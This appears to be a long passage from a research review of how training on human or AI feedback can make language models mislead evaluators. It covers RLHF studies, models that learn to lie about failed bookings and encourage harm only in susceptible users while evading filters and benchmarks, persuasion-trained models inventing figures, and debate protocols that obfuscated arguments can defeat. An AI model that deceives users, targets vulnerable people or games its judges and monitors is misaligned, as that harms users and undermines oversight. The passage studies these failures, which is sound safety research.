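The programming result is the better example of a created failure. Before RLHF, the model had learned to imitate correct programs, and its incorrect programs usually failed the evaluators' first test. After training on two simple tests, its incorrect programs got past the evaluators more often. The evaluators could run the programs and had the full problem description, so they had the information they needed. But the result depends on only ten evaluators and on a reward that Wen and colleagues designed to resemble how such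 evaluators work.

The reading result fits the definition of an amplified failure better. Before RLHF, the model already invented evidence, and the evaluators already accepted more than 40% of its wrong answers. Training then made those answers more convincing. The reward model didn't have the story, but what the model learned from it also worked on the evaluators, who had the story and could check the answers a little.

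The human study compared models only before and after training, so neither result shows how the failure grows with optimisation pressure. A steady rise in the false positive rate through training would be much stronger evidence that this pressure causes the failure.

The human-parity defence only partly excuses the reading failure. A person who read a tenth of a story couldn't reliably answer questions about the rest either. But a careful person would say so, or offer an honest guess, and would not invent quotations. The task required the model to choose an answer and defend it, and the reward did not encourage it to admit that it didn't know.

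### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Fluri, who worked on the re-examination, also helped supervise *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the evidence researchers need depends on the kind of claim they make. A claim about what caused a model's behaviour needs more support than a claim about what the model did, including controls that rule out simpler explanations. The paper gives the example of models that appeared to resist being shut down. A later investigation traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

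By this standard, the finding that these evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these trained models still largely holds after the re-examination. The claim that standard RLHF caused the increase is much less certain, at least for the reading task.

A better test would use the same newer language model and the same prompts throughout, and vary only who receives the full story during training:

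| Model in training | Reward model | What a higher false positive rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Full story | Full story | RLHF can mislead people even without the disputed faults |
| Full story | No story | A judge without the evidence is enough to cause the problem |
| Shortened story | Full story | A model that can't find the answer learns to bluff even a well-informed judge |
| Shortened story | No story | The original effect also occurs with a newer model |

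The reward models should be trained on judgments from people who had the story but only three minutes to judge each answer, so that the training data contains the actual mistakes of hurried people rather than a guess at them. A different group should judge the results under the same conditions at several points during training. A third group with unlimited time would show which errors come from haste, and a model trained on the true reward would serve as a control, as in the original study.

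The human part needn't be much larger than the original, which took 150 hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 45% to 55%, researchers would need about 390 verdicts on wrong answers from each model, if the verdicts are independent. Testing the four trained models and the model they started from would therefore take 1,950 verdicts, or just under 100 hours at three minutes each. Testing more points during training, or collecting verdicts to train the reward models, would take more time. Detecting a rise as large as the original one, from 41% to 65%, would take only about 64 verdicts per model.

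## Training on the reactions of users and audiences

Companies can also train a chatbot on its users' reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings, heart emojis or signs that someone wants to keep talking. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna and colleagues call feedback from paid annotators "importantly different from user feedback".

### How users differ from annotators

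Annotators usually follow written guidelines and rate answers to other people's requests, so they have little to gain from what an answer says. Users rate answers to their own requests, so someone tempted to gamble may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that says one more game is fine. An annotator reading the same answer would probably mark it down.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons users may reward bad answers. Users like to have their views confirmed, and they often react before they feel the consequences of following advice. They can't see everything the chatbot does. A few may deliberately reward harmful behaviour.

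Some users are also much easier to mislead than others, and a chatbot may be able to identify them. A model generally has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so training can reward only tricks that work on annotators in general. But when users do the rating, the model has their messages and any profile saved from earlier conversations, so training can reward it for treating susceptible users differently.

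Developers have good reasons to want this feedback anyway. It is free, and it comes from the people who actually use the product.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on feedback with these weaknesses. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, and used language models to play the users. After each conversation, the simulated user rated the chatbot from 1 to 10. They then trained the model on the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process with new conversations.

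| Setting | Why bad behaviour earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | The user wanted encouragement to do something harmful | Encourage it |
| Booking tickets | The booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or question whether the user should go |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users who made the harmful choice enjoyed it at first and rated the chatbot higher | Leave out the risks |
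| Political questions | The user liked agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, the trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to steal medicine and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

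### Singling out susceptible users

In the first therapy experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users prefer good advice and gave each user a profile. The profiles of users who still rewarded harmful encouragement suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and behave properly with the rest.

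Training on user ratings can reward a model for encouraging a harmful habit only in users who are susceptible to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouraging the habit raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 4.84 points, but encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.06. A developer watching the average would hardly notice such a small change.

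The model doesn't need a perfect way to identify these users. If some clue appears in every susceptible user's profile and in 1% of other users' profiles, about 67% of the users with that clue are susceptible. Encouraging everyone with the clue still raises the average rating, although about a third of them would have preferred good advice.

The clue that identifies susceptible users can be arbitrary. In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible, the two groups' profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The model learned to target the susceptible users even faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In another version, both groups had identical profiles and opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It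 behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

The problem is hard to find because the model targets susceptible users. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from a susceptible user. Standard tests don't include these users. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

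### Safeguards that partly failed

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety-training examples into every round. This did little to reduce harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's benchmark scores, so developers who relied on the benchmarks might have thought the problem was solved.

They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. GPT-4o-mini could see the failed bookings, and its instructions said hiding errors from the user was deceptive, but it still missed much of this behaviour.

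A filter acts as a second evaluator, so training favours whatever pleases the user and gets past the filter. In the therapy and political conversations, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and only rarely stated a harmful motive, so a monitor that looked only for stated bad intentions would have found very few. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

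### What happened with real users

These experiments can't show how often real users reward harmful advice. Some settings were artificial, since the booking tool always failed and harmful choices led to higher ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that manipulation can emerge under plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it would be. They considered a similar experiment with real users too costly and possibly unethical.

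Since then, developers have reported milder problems in real products. The best-known case is a sycophantic GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a Meta chatbot to earn heart emojis.

Han and colleagues used a million examples to train a reward model that predicted whether users would give a message a heart. Users did so for about one message in a thousand, often to close a conversation warmly. The researchers combined this reward model with others for helpfulness and safety, which had learned from annotators, and trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, with the heart score weighted at 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

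In a live trial, the second version received 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third received 28% more. If the first version received 10 hearts per 10,000 messages, a 28% rise would add about three. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in Han and colleagues' own tests, although they write that training maintained both. The version with 28% more hearts lost the most helpfulness. The heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to being refused.

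Optimizing too strongly for heart reactions made the model repeat closing phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Some of this probably came from an error in the reward model. A user may put a heart on the last message to thank the chatbot for the whole conversation, and the reward model may then attribute the heart to the goodbye.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how developers improved another production chatbot, reports similar trouble with thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave them at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and skipped them after useful clarifying questions. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. The developers decided not to optimise directly for users' reactions and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

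The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommendation system, argues instead that users' reactions directly reflect what they want, so training on them reduces the risk of exploiting a reward model's errors. In live tests, training on users' reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. Training directly on reactions avoids errors that only the reward model makes, but it can't correct the users' own errors, and watch time doesn't show whether people were glad they watched.

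### Competing for customers, voters and readers

A company may train a model to persuade people who never asked it for anything. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to these sources.

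For each source, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 characters. The simplest training method taught the model to imitate the version that most characters preferred. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the characters' comments. The table gives the results for text feedback. GPT-4o did the flagging. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference to the audience.

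| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem | Share of messages flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% → 4.8% |
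| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Populist language in campaign statements also became more common, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts. About 17 of 1,024 posts contained invented figures before training, compared with 49 afterwards. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The evidence on sales is much weaker, because Llama's increase was only about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. That is less than the variation El and Zou found when they ran the same check three times on the untrained model, with results from 1.8% to 2.5%. Llama's social media posts became more popular with the audience while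 containing fewer invented figures, so gaining popularity didn't always require dishonesty.

### What a simulated audience can show

An experiment with simulated people can show that a model learns through training to find and exploit whatever its audience rewards, but not that real people reward the same things. El and Zou's simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so they couldn't check claims against a product description. El and Zou point out that real people have other knowledge and may punish a seller for making something up.

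The simulated people were also odd, and one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training still made the models more popular and, on average, increased misrepresentation and populist language. But it did not change the average amount of invented figures in campaign statements, so the earlier increase in those depended on the audience.

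El and Zou also asked 38 people to compare sales pitches from 49 pairs, each with one pitch from Llama before training and one from after. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the trained model's style appeals to real people. The study barely tests whether they fall for false claims, because if 2.6% of pitches contain a misrepresentation, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have one.

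El and Zou add that a simulated customer may be realistic if people start using AI agents to do their shopping. A seller's model would then have to persuade the buyer's agent, which might have the same weaknesses that the seller's model learned to exploit in training.

### Steering real people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, give more direct evidence that a strategy trained on a model of people can also work on people. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in simple tasks. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer those predicted choices towards a goal, and let it control parts of the task for new participants. The method resembles RLHF in that one model learns to imitate human reactions and another learns to elicit the reactions it is rewarded for.

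In the first task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might give a reward. The adversary controlled when each square gave a reward, but it had to assign the same number of rewards to both. Participants chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

In the second task, people pressed a key when they saw a common symbol but not when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. The 139 participants who faced it made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

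The third task was a game in which people decided how much money to entrust to the adversary, and the adversary decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train one adversary for a selfish goal, earning as much as possible, and another for a fair one, making both players' earnings equal. The first earned more than a random strategy did, and the second left a smaller gap between the players' earnings.

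In the first task, simulated participants chose the adversary's target 76% of the time and real ones chose it 70% of the time, so most of its influence carried over. The accuracy of the simulation mattered, though. When Dezfouli and colleagues instead trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm, it steered the simulated human participants to its target only 58% of the time. A chatbot trained on a poor simulation of its users may similarly learn tricks that don't work on real users.

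These results show that an optimiser can find weaknesses in human decisions without anyone telling it what they are. But we can't use the success rates to predict how well a chatbot would manipulate people, because the tasks involved almost no language and the stakes were tiny. Each reward in the first task was worth one cent.

### What training added

A faithful imitator of careful human advisers would seldom encourage addiction or lie about a booking. The model that Williams and colleagues started with seldom did either, although its safety training makes it only a rough substitute for such an imitator. These failures became more common and more extreme during further training, so they are best described as created by it. Agreement with users' political views was already common before the further training, so it is better described as amplified. The Meta chatbot's habit of sending love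 is also better described as amplified, because users already tended to put hearts on warm goodbyes.

Users miss some failures, and they see others but approve of them. A traveller can't see that a booking has failed until later. But when a chatbot gives someone permission to gamble, that person can see what it said and approves anyway, while most outsiders would object. Giving that person more time to read the answer wouldn't help much, but asking for a rating a month later might.

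### Salespeople, politicians and honest advisers

People exploit each other's weaknesses too. Dezfouli and colleagues begin by mentioning advertisers, confidence tricksters and politicians, and Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* describes how businesses can profit from customers' predictable errors of judgement. A defender of training on user feedback could argue that the incentives are to blame and the AI has added nothing new, because a salesperson on commission would learn much the same tricks as these models.

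The incentives are probably to blame, but the developers chose them. If we compare a model only with a person who earns the same rewards, we can excuse anything those rewards encourage, including every created failure. The comparison should depend on the job people expect the AI to do. Someone who asks a chatbot about a gambling problem wants an honest adviser, and a good adviser wouldn't encourage the gambling to get a better rating, even though a dishonest one might.

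A person with the same incentives might behave better than the model. A salesperson, for example, may have a conscience, a reputation to protect or a fear of being sued, since American law bans deceptive commercial practices. Training a model on thumbs-up scores provides none of these restraints unless developers add them. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train a model on election messages, but it had no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

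A salesperson also talks to far fewer people than a model does. If customers who like red happened to be easier to mislead, a salesperson would be unlikely to notice, but a model trained on many thousands of conversations could learn the pattern and use it with every such customer.

The human-parity defence is more reasonable for advertising and campaigning, where people expect the writer to take a side. The fair comparison is with a human copywriter who has the same product description, instructions to stay truthful and legal duties. El and Zou's models misrepresented products in about 1% to 3% of their pitches. Human copywriters may do so more often, but El and Zou didn't test any. If human copywriters are worse, replacing them with these models could reduce deceptive advertising, even if training the models to sell makes them somewhat less honest.

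## Debate before a judge whose errors are unknown

When a model trains on people's ratings, nobody gains by pointing out what the raters have missed. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other in short statements, after which a human decides which of them gave more true and useful information. Whatever one debater wins, the other loses, so each can gain by pointing out what the human has missed.

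If a program passes a judge's simple tests but fails on difficult inputs, the opponent in a debate can win by naming one input that breaks it, and the judge only has to try that input. The judge still has the same blind spot, but the model can't exploit it if the opponent can find and demonstrate the fault. This doesn't require an exact imitation of a trustworthy person.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short for an AI but far too long to write out in steps that a person can check. Long arguments therefore have to be broken up. One debater divides a claim into subclaims, the other disputes one of them, and they divide that one again. With ten subclaims at each stage, six stages narrow a million steps to one, and the judge checks only that step.

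Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can directly check answers that have short proofs (the class NP). With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to include problems without short proofs. In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it.

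Irving, who became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, describes debate as a shortcut through a huge computation. The full computation would check every branch of an argument, while debate follows only one. The shortcut can fail because the debaters can't find the branch that contains the mistake. The full computation can also fail because people give wrong answers at the ends of its branches. In that case, even a perfect shortcut leads to the wrong result.

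### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. As they went, they countered several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it had meant. To prevent this, they introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, without access to what was said later.

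Researchers couldn't fix the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong. If one of an argument's thousand steps is wrong and the judge checks 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 2%. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

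Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite but extremely hard to factor. In a slightly tidied version, the dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. The honest debater can prove that it isn't, so one of the claims must be false, but working out which one would be a large step towards factoring the number.

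Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. Their physics examples were harder to tell apart from honest arguments. To build one, a debater starts with a false answer and looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and defends the subclaim in the same way. After several rounds, the mistake could be almost anywhere in a large tree of plausible claims.

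They concluded that debate might be trustworthy only for arguments that are small compared with the computation used in training, or for arguments that stay correct unless many steps fail. Experts are often justifiably confident for reasons that fit neither description, such as intuition built up over hundreds of cases.

Debate training could reward a model for hiding a mistake where even the model can't find it. A human expert in the honest debater's place couldn't find the flaw either, but the fair comparison is again between the model that made the argument and a human author, and human experts seldom try to hide mistakes this way.

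### What the prover–estimator protocol repairs

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the second debater's task. A prover still divides the claim into subclaims, but the opponent, now called the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

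In the RSA-2048 example, suppose X is chosen so that the missing factor is equally likely to be on either side of it. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 50%. To win, the prover would have to identify which estimate is too high, but it can't factor the number either, so it does no better than chance. Since the conclusion needs both claims, it can't be more than 50% likely, so the judge has no reason to accept it and hiding the flaw no longer helps the debater.

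The protocol aims to let an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. This depends on several assumptions, including stability, which means that small changes in the estimated probabilities shouldn't change the conclusion. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 1,000 separate steps, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%, so the prover can't establish the conclusion this way. The protocol therefore protects against false arguments partly by excluding true ones that are too sensitive to small changes in the estimates.

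The prover also has to know how to answer the subclaims correctly, and Irving stresses that both debaters must have the same heuristics, for instance by being copies of one model. A stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot assess. One reader of the paper admired its mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation threatens debate in general. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists a trial with human participants as work still to be done.

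### A judge who is wrong on a fraction ε of questions

Even if the debaters always find the disputed step, a person has to judge it. In 2025, researchers at UK AISI, including Irving, proposed a way to make debate tolerate some of that person's mistakes. They treat the judge as an oracle H that answers any question x. Asking H the same question several times helps against random mistakes but not systematic ones.

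They assume that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without knowing which ones. If μ is the distribution from which the questions come, then

Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a set of questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes, provided the set has probability at most ε under μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only with an argument that would still hold despite errors on any such set.

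This rule blocks false claims because the questions the judge gets wrong form a set of size at most ε. Bob can choose exactly those questions and put in the right answers. The debate then runs as if the judge made no mistakes, so Alice loses if her claim is false.

The drawback is that Bob may also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose that ε is 1% and Alice truthfully argues that a drug is safe. If her case depends on one question about a chemical reaction, Bob can change the answer and win. If it draws on 10,000 typical questions and holds as long as 95% of the answers are right, he can change only about 100 of them, and she wins.

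Bob can't write down his set, since it would have to cover every possible question. The proposal therefore uses a saved copy of him, called Cliff. When a question comes up, the debaters ask Cliff whether Bob may overwrite the answer, and then reset Cliff so that he can't adapt his choices to the debate. Developers test Cliff on questions drawn from μ to make sure he doesn't claim too many. If the limit is 1%, he should claim about 100 out of 10,000.

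This would require Cliff to work out a great deal in advance, and the researchers hadn't found a way to let him do it gradually. If the debaters have limited computing power, the rule can also cover only sets of mistakes that someone can describe efficiently, and human errors may not form such a set.

### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters bring

The biggest difficulty is deciding whether μ should describe the questions people normally face or the questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge. A judge can do very well on ordinary questions and badly on the ones debaters raise.

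Suppose that the judge is wrong on a random 1% of ordinary questions, and that a dishonest debater has learned to recognise those questions. If the debater could rest its case on any of ten questions, there is about a 10% chance that the judge gets at least one of them wrong. If it has 200 to choose from, the chance is 87%, and the judge will be wrong on the deciding question in that share of debates unless the opponent can steer the debate elsewhere.

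The quantilizer bound applies here too. If training makes no question more than k times as common as normal, the judge's error rate can't exceed kε. In this example k is at least 87, and ordinary debate training does nothing to keep it low.

If a model copies the judge's answers to ordinary questions, the 1% is an inherited failure, and the human-parity defence can reasonably excuse it. The 87% is a created failure, because an honest expert presenting a case to the same judge would mostly raise ordinary questions and seldom raise one the judge gets wrong.

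Bob's power to overwrite answers doesn't remove the problem. If μ describes ordinary questions, an ideal Bob can correct all the judge's mistakes, because they make up only 1% of those questions. But he can also overwrite every answer about a subject people seldom ask about, so Alice can't win an honest argument on that subject. If μ describes the questions debaters bring, Bob can overwrite only 1% of the answers while the judge gets 87% wrong, so nearly all the mistakes remain. In either case, a real Bob may not know which answers are wrong.

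The UK AISI researchers accept that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough to make debate safe. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would then have to assume that people answer those questions well, which is much harder to justify.

### Can anyone measure ε?

A commenter on the proposal asked how researchers could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that they can sometimes get better answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time. If such a team disagreed with the judge on 8 of 1,000 questions drawn from μ, ε would be roughly 0.8%.

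That estimate misses every error that the team shares with the judge. More time doesn't always help either. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people who checked GPT-4's answers by researching them online became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong.

Irving's other suggestion was to increase ε until the protocol starts to interfere with useful work, then reduce it a little. He had a low opinion of this option, though he expects developers to set many safety parameters this way. It would show how much judge error the protocol can guard against without interfering with useful work, but not whether the judge's actual error rate is below that level.

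The commenter also doubted that an argument about a hard question could survive Bob's rule. Suppose the judge is an oracle that can determine whether any given computer program eventually stops, and the debate is about one program. Bob can overwrite every answer that bears on that program, because these are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

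This objection is serious for questions that depend on a few special facts. Whether a new AI system is safe to release may be such a question, since ordinary questions may reveal little about it. The objection is weaker for questions that can be answered with evidence from many ordinary questions, as in the drug example, but those may not be the questions for which people most need debate.

In a related discussion, Wei Dai applied his worry about unfamiliar situations to the judges of debates, who might give confused answers or need a lot of time for philosophical reasoning. Irving broadly agreed. He hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when the debaters' questions differ too much from the ones people handle well. He said that if the most important questions all differ too much, the method won't be competitive with less careful ones.

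Irving compared this to using Newtonian physics without knowing relativity. People noticed where Newton's theory began to fail long before they had a replacement, so a debate might at least show that a question is outside the range where human judgement is reliable. Dai answered that people can't describe that range precisely for philosophy, and that relying on a theory known to be wrong would be disastrous if adversaries could exploit it. Irving conceded that his approach works only if people can get by without the best answers, which they might not be able to do if AIs with better theories were competing against them.

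### Debates with biased human judges

Debate can correct people who start with the wrong belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about ten scientific developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

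The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one answer, which was false half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. Accuracy in that group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's lower starting point may explain part of the difference between these changes. Combining several judges' votes after the debate, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

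Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that debate had a similar advantage over a single adviser when people judged claims about COVID-19. Judges with mainstream views benefited most, while debate mainly reduced overconfidence among sceptical judges. Recchia and colleagues saw less benefit from a simpler format. In a preliminary experiment, people who had talked to a language model answered 69% of questions correctly, and people who also read one argument for each side answered 73% correctly. The model alone scored 75%.

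None of these debaters had been trained to persuade the judge. Carro and colleagues say their results describe average performance, not the worst case, in which a debater looks for claims the judge is likely to get wrong. Two other experiments come closer to that case.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can gain by appealing to the judge's biases. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit in a detective story with a known solution, and the other accused an innocent suspect. A language model then rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim for the judge to anchor on. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

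The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four tactics had effects of 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way, which selected for debates that were likely to have an effect. They also left the opponent's words unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, as debate relies on opponents to do. The 30% of judges who correctly identified which side had used a biased style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. An opponent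 who exposed the tactic might therefore have reduced its effect, though judges who are good at spotting bias may simply be harder to mislead.

The debaters in that study followed instructions to use these tactics. Researchers can find out whether training teaches the tactics only by training the debaters, and so far they have done this mainly with AI judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In another, a copy of the trained model first criticised the solution, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it.

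Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while their accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak, so developers who couldn't check the answers wouldn't have to guess when to stop training.

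These results depended on limiting the length of the criticism. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Training against the judge had created a failure in a method meant to prevent such failures, although the judge was an AI, not a person. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning this way, but they also kept it from fully explaining complicated mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

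## Automated alignment research measured against human research

Some researchers hope to hand much of alignment research to AI agents, which are language models that can run code, search the web and work for days without help. Human research contains undetected mistakes too, as a defender of this plan can point out. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) agree, but argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the agents' mistakes will probably be harder to find than those of human researchers.

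Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps make the next one safe. People and agents study the next model and combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the model is to be scheming, meaning secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the model, and it helps assess its successor. People do less of the research each time. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

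### Research that people judge badly

Research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks don't, and reasonable experts may disagree about the results. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't explain exactly how they know. Bowkis and colleagues focus on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

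A safety assessment depends on at least two of these. Developers can't safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone has to judge what this evidence implies about the model's behavior after deployment, and combine many findings into one estimate, allowing for the possibility that they are all wrong for the same reason.

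People have often made bad judgements like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, although they had no good evidence for it. Later experiments corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because they might discover their mistake only after a dangerous model has been deployed.

Human researchers would face the same difficulties if they worked without agents. The human-parity defence is reasonable where agents only make the same bad judgements as people, at the same rate. But Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why automation could make things worse.

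### What automation adds

Optimisation pressure is the most familiar of the five. It favours errors that reviewers miss, which are failures created by training. Human researchers also want approval, but a person receives a limited number of reviews in a career, while training can use many thousands of verdicts.

The problem could get worse if agents also invent the measures of success. People devised "performance gap recovered", the score used in weak-to-strong experiments, and agents later worked to raise it. If an agent devises a score with an unnoticed flaw, every later study that optimises the score may exploit that flaw.

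Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't, because they work so differently. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model taking the test could see the name. Language models can also sometimes recognise an author from subtle features of a text, so the model might recognise a test from details that no human reviewer would check.

These unfamiliar mistakes are another kind of failure, neither inherited from evaluators nor created by training against them. A faithful imitator of human researchers would seldom choose that file name, and choosing it earns no extra approval, so training harder for approval needn't make it more common. Yudkowsky's hidden transmitter was similar, because the cube test neither rewarded nor removed it. Reviewers may miss unfamiliar mistakes because they learned what to look for from other people's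 work. Once someone notices one, though, it may be easy to correct and to check for later.

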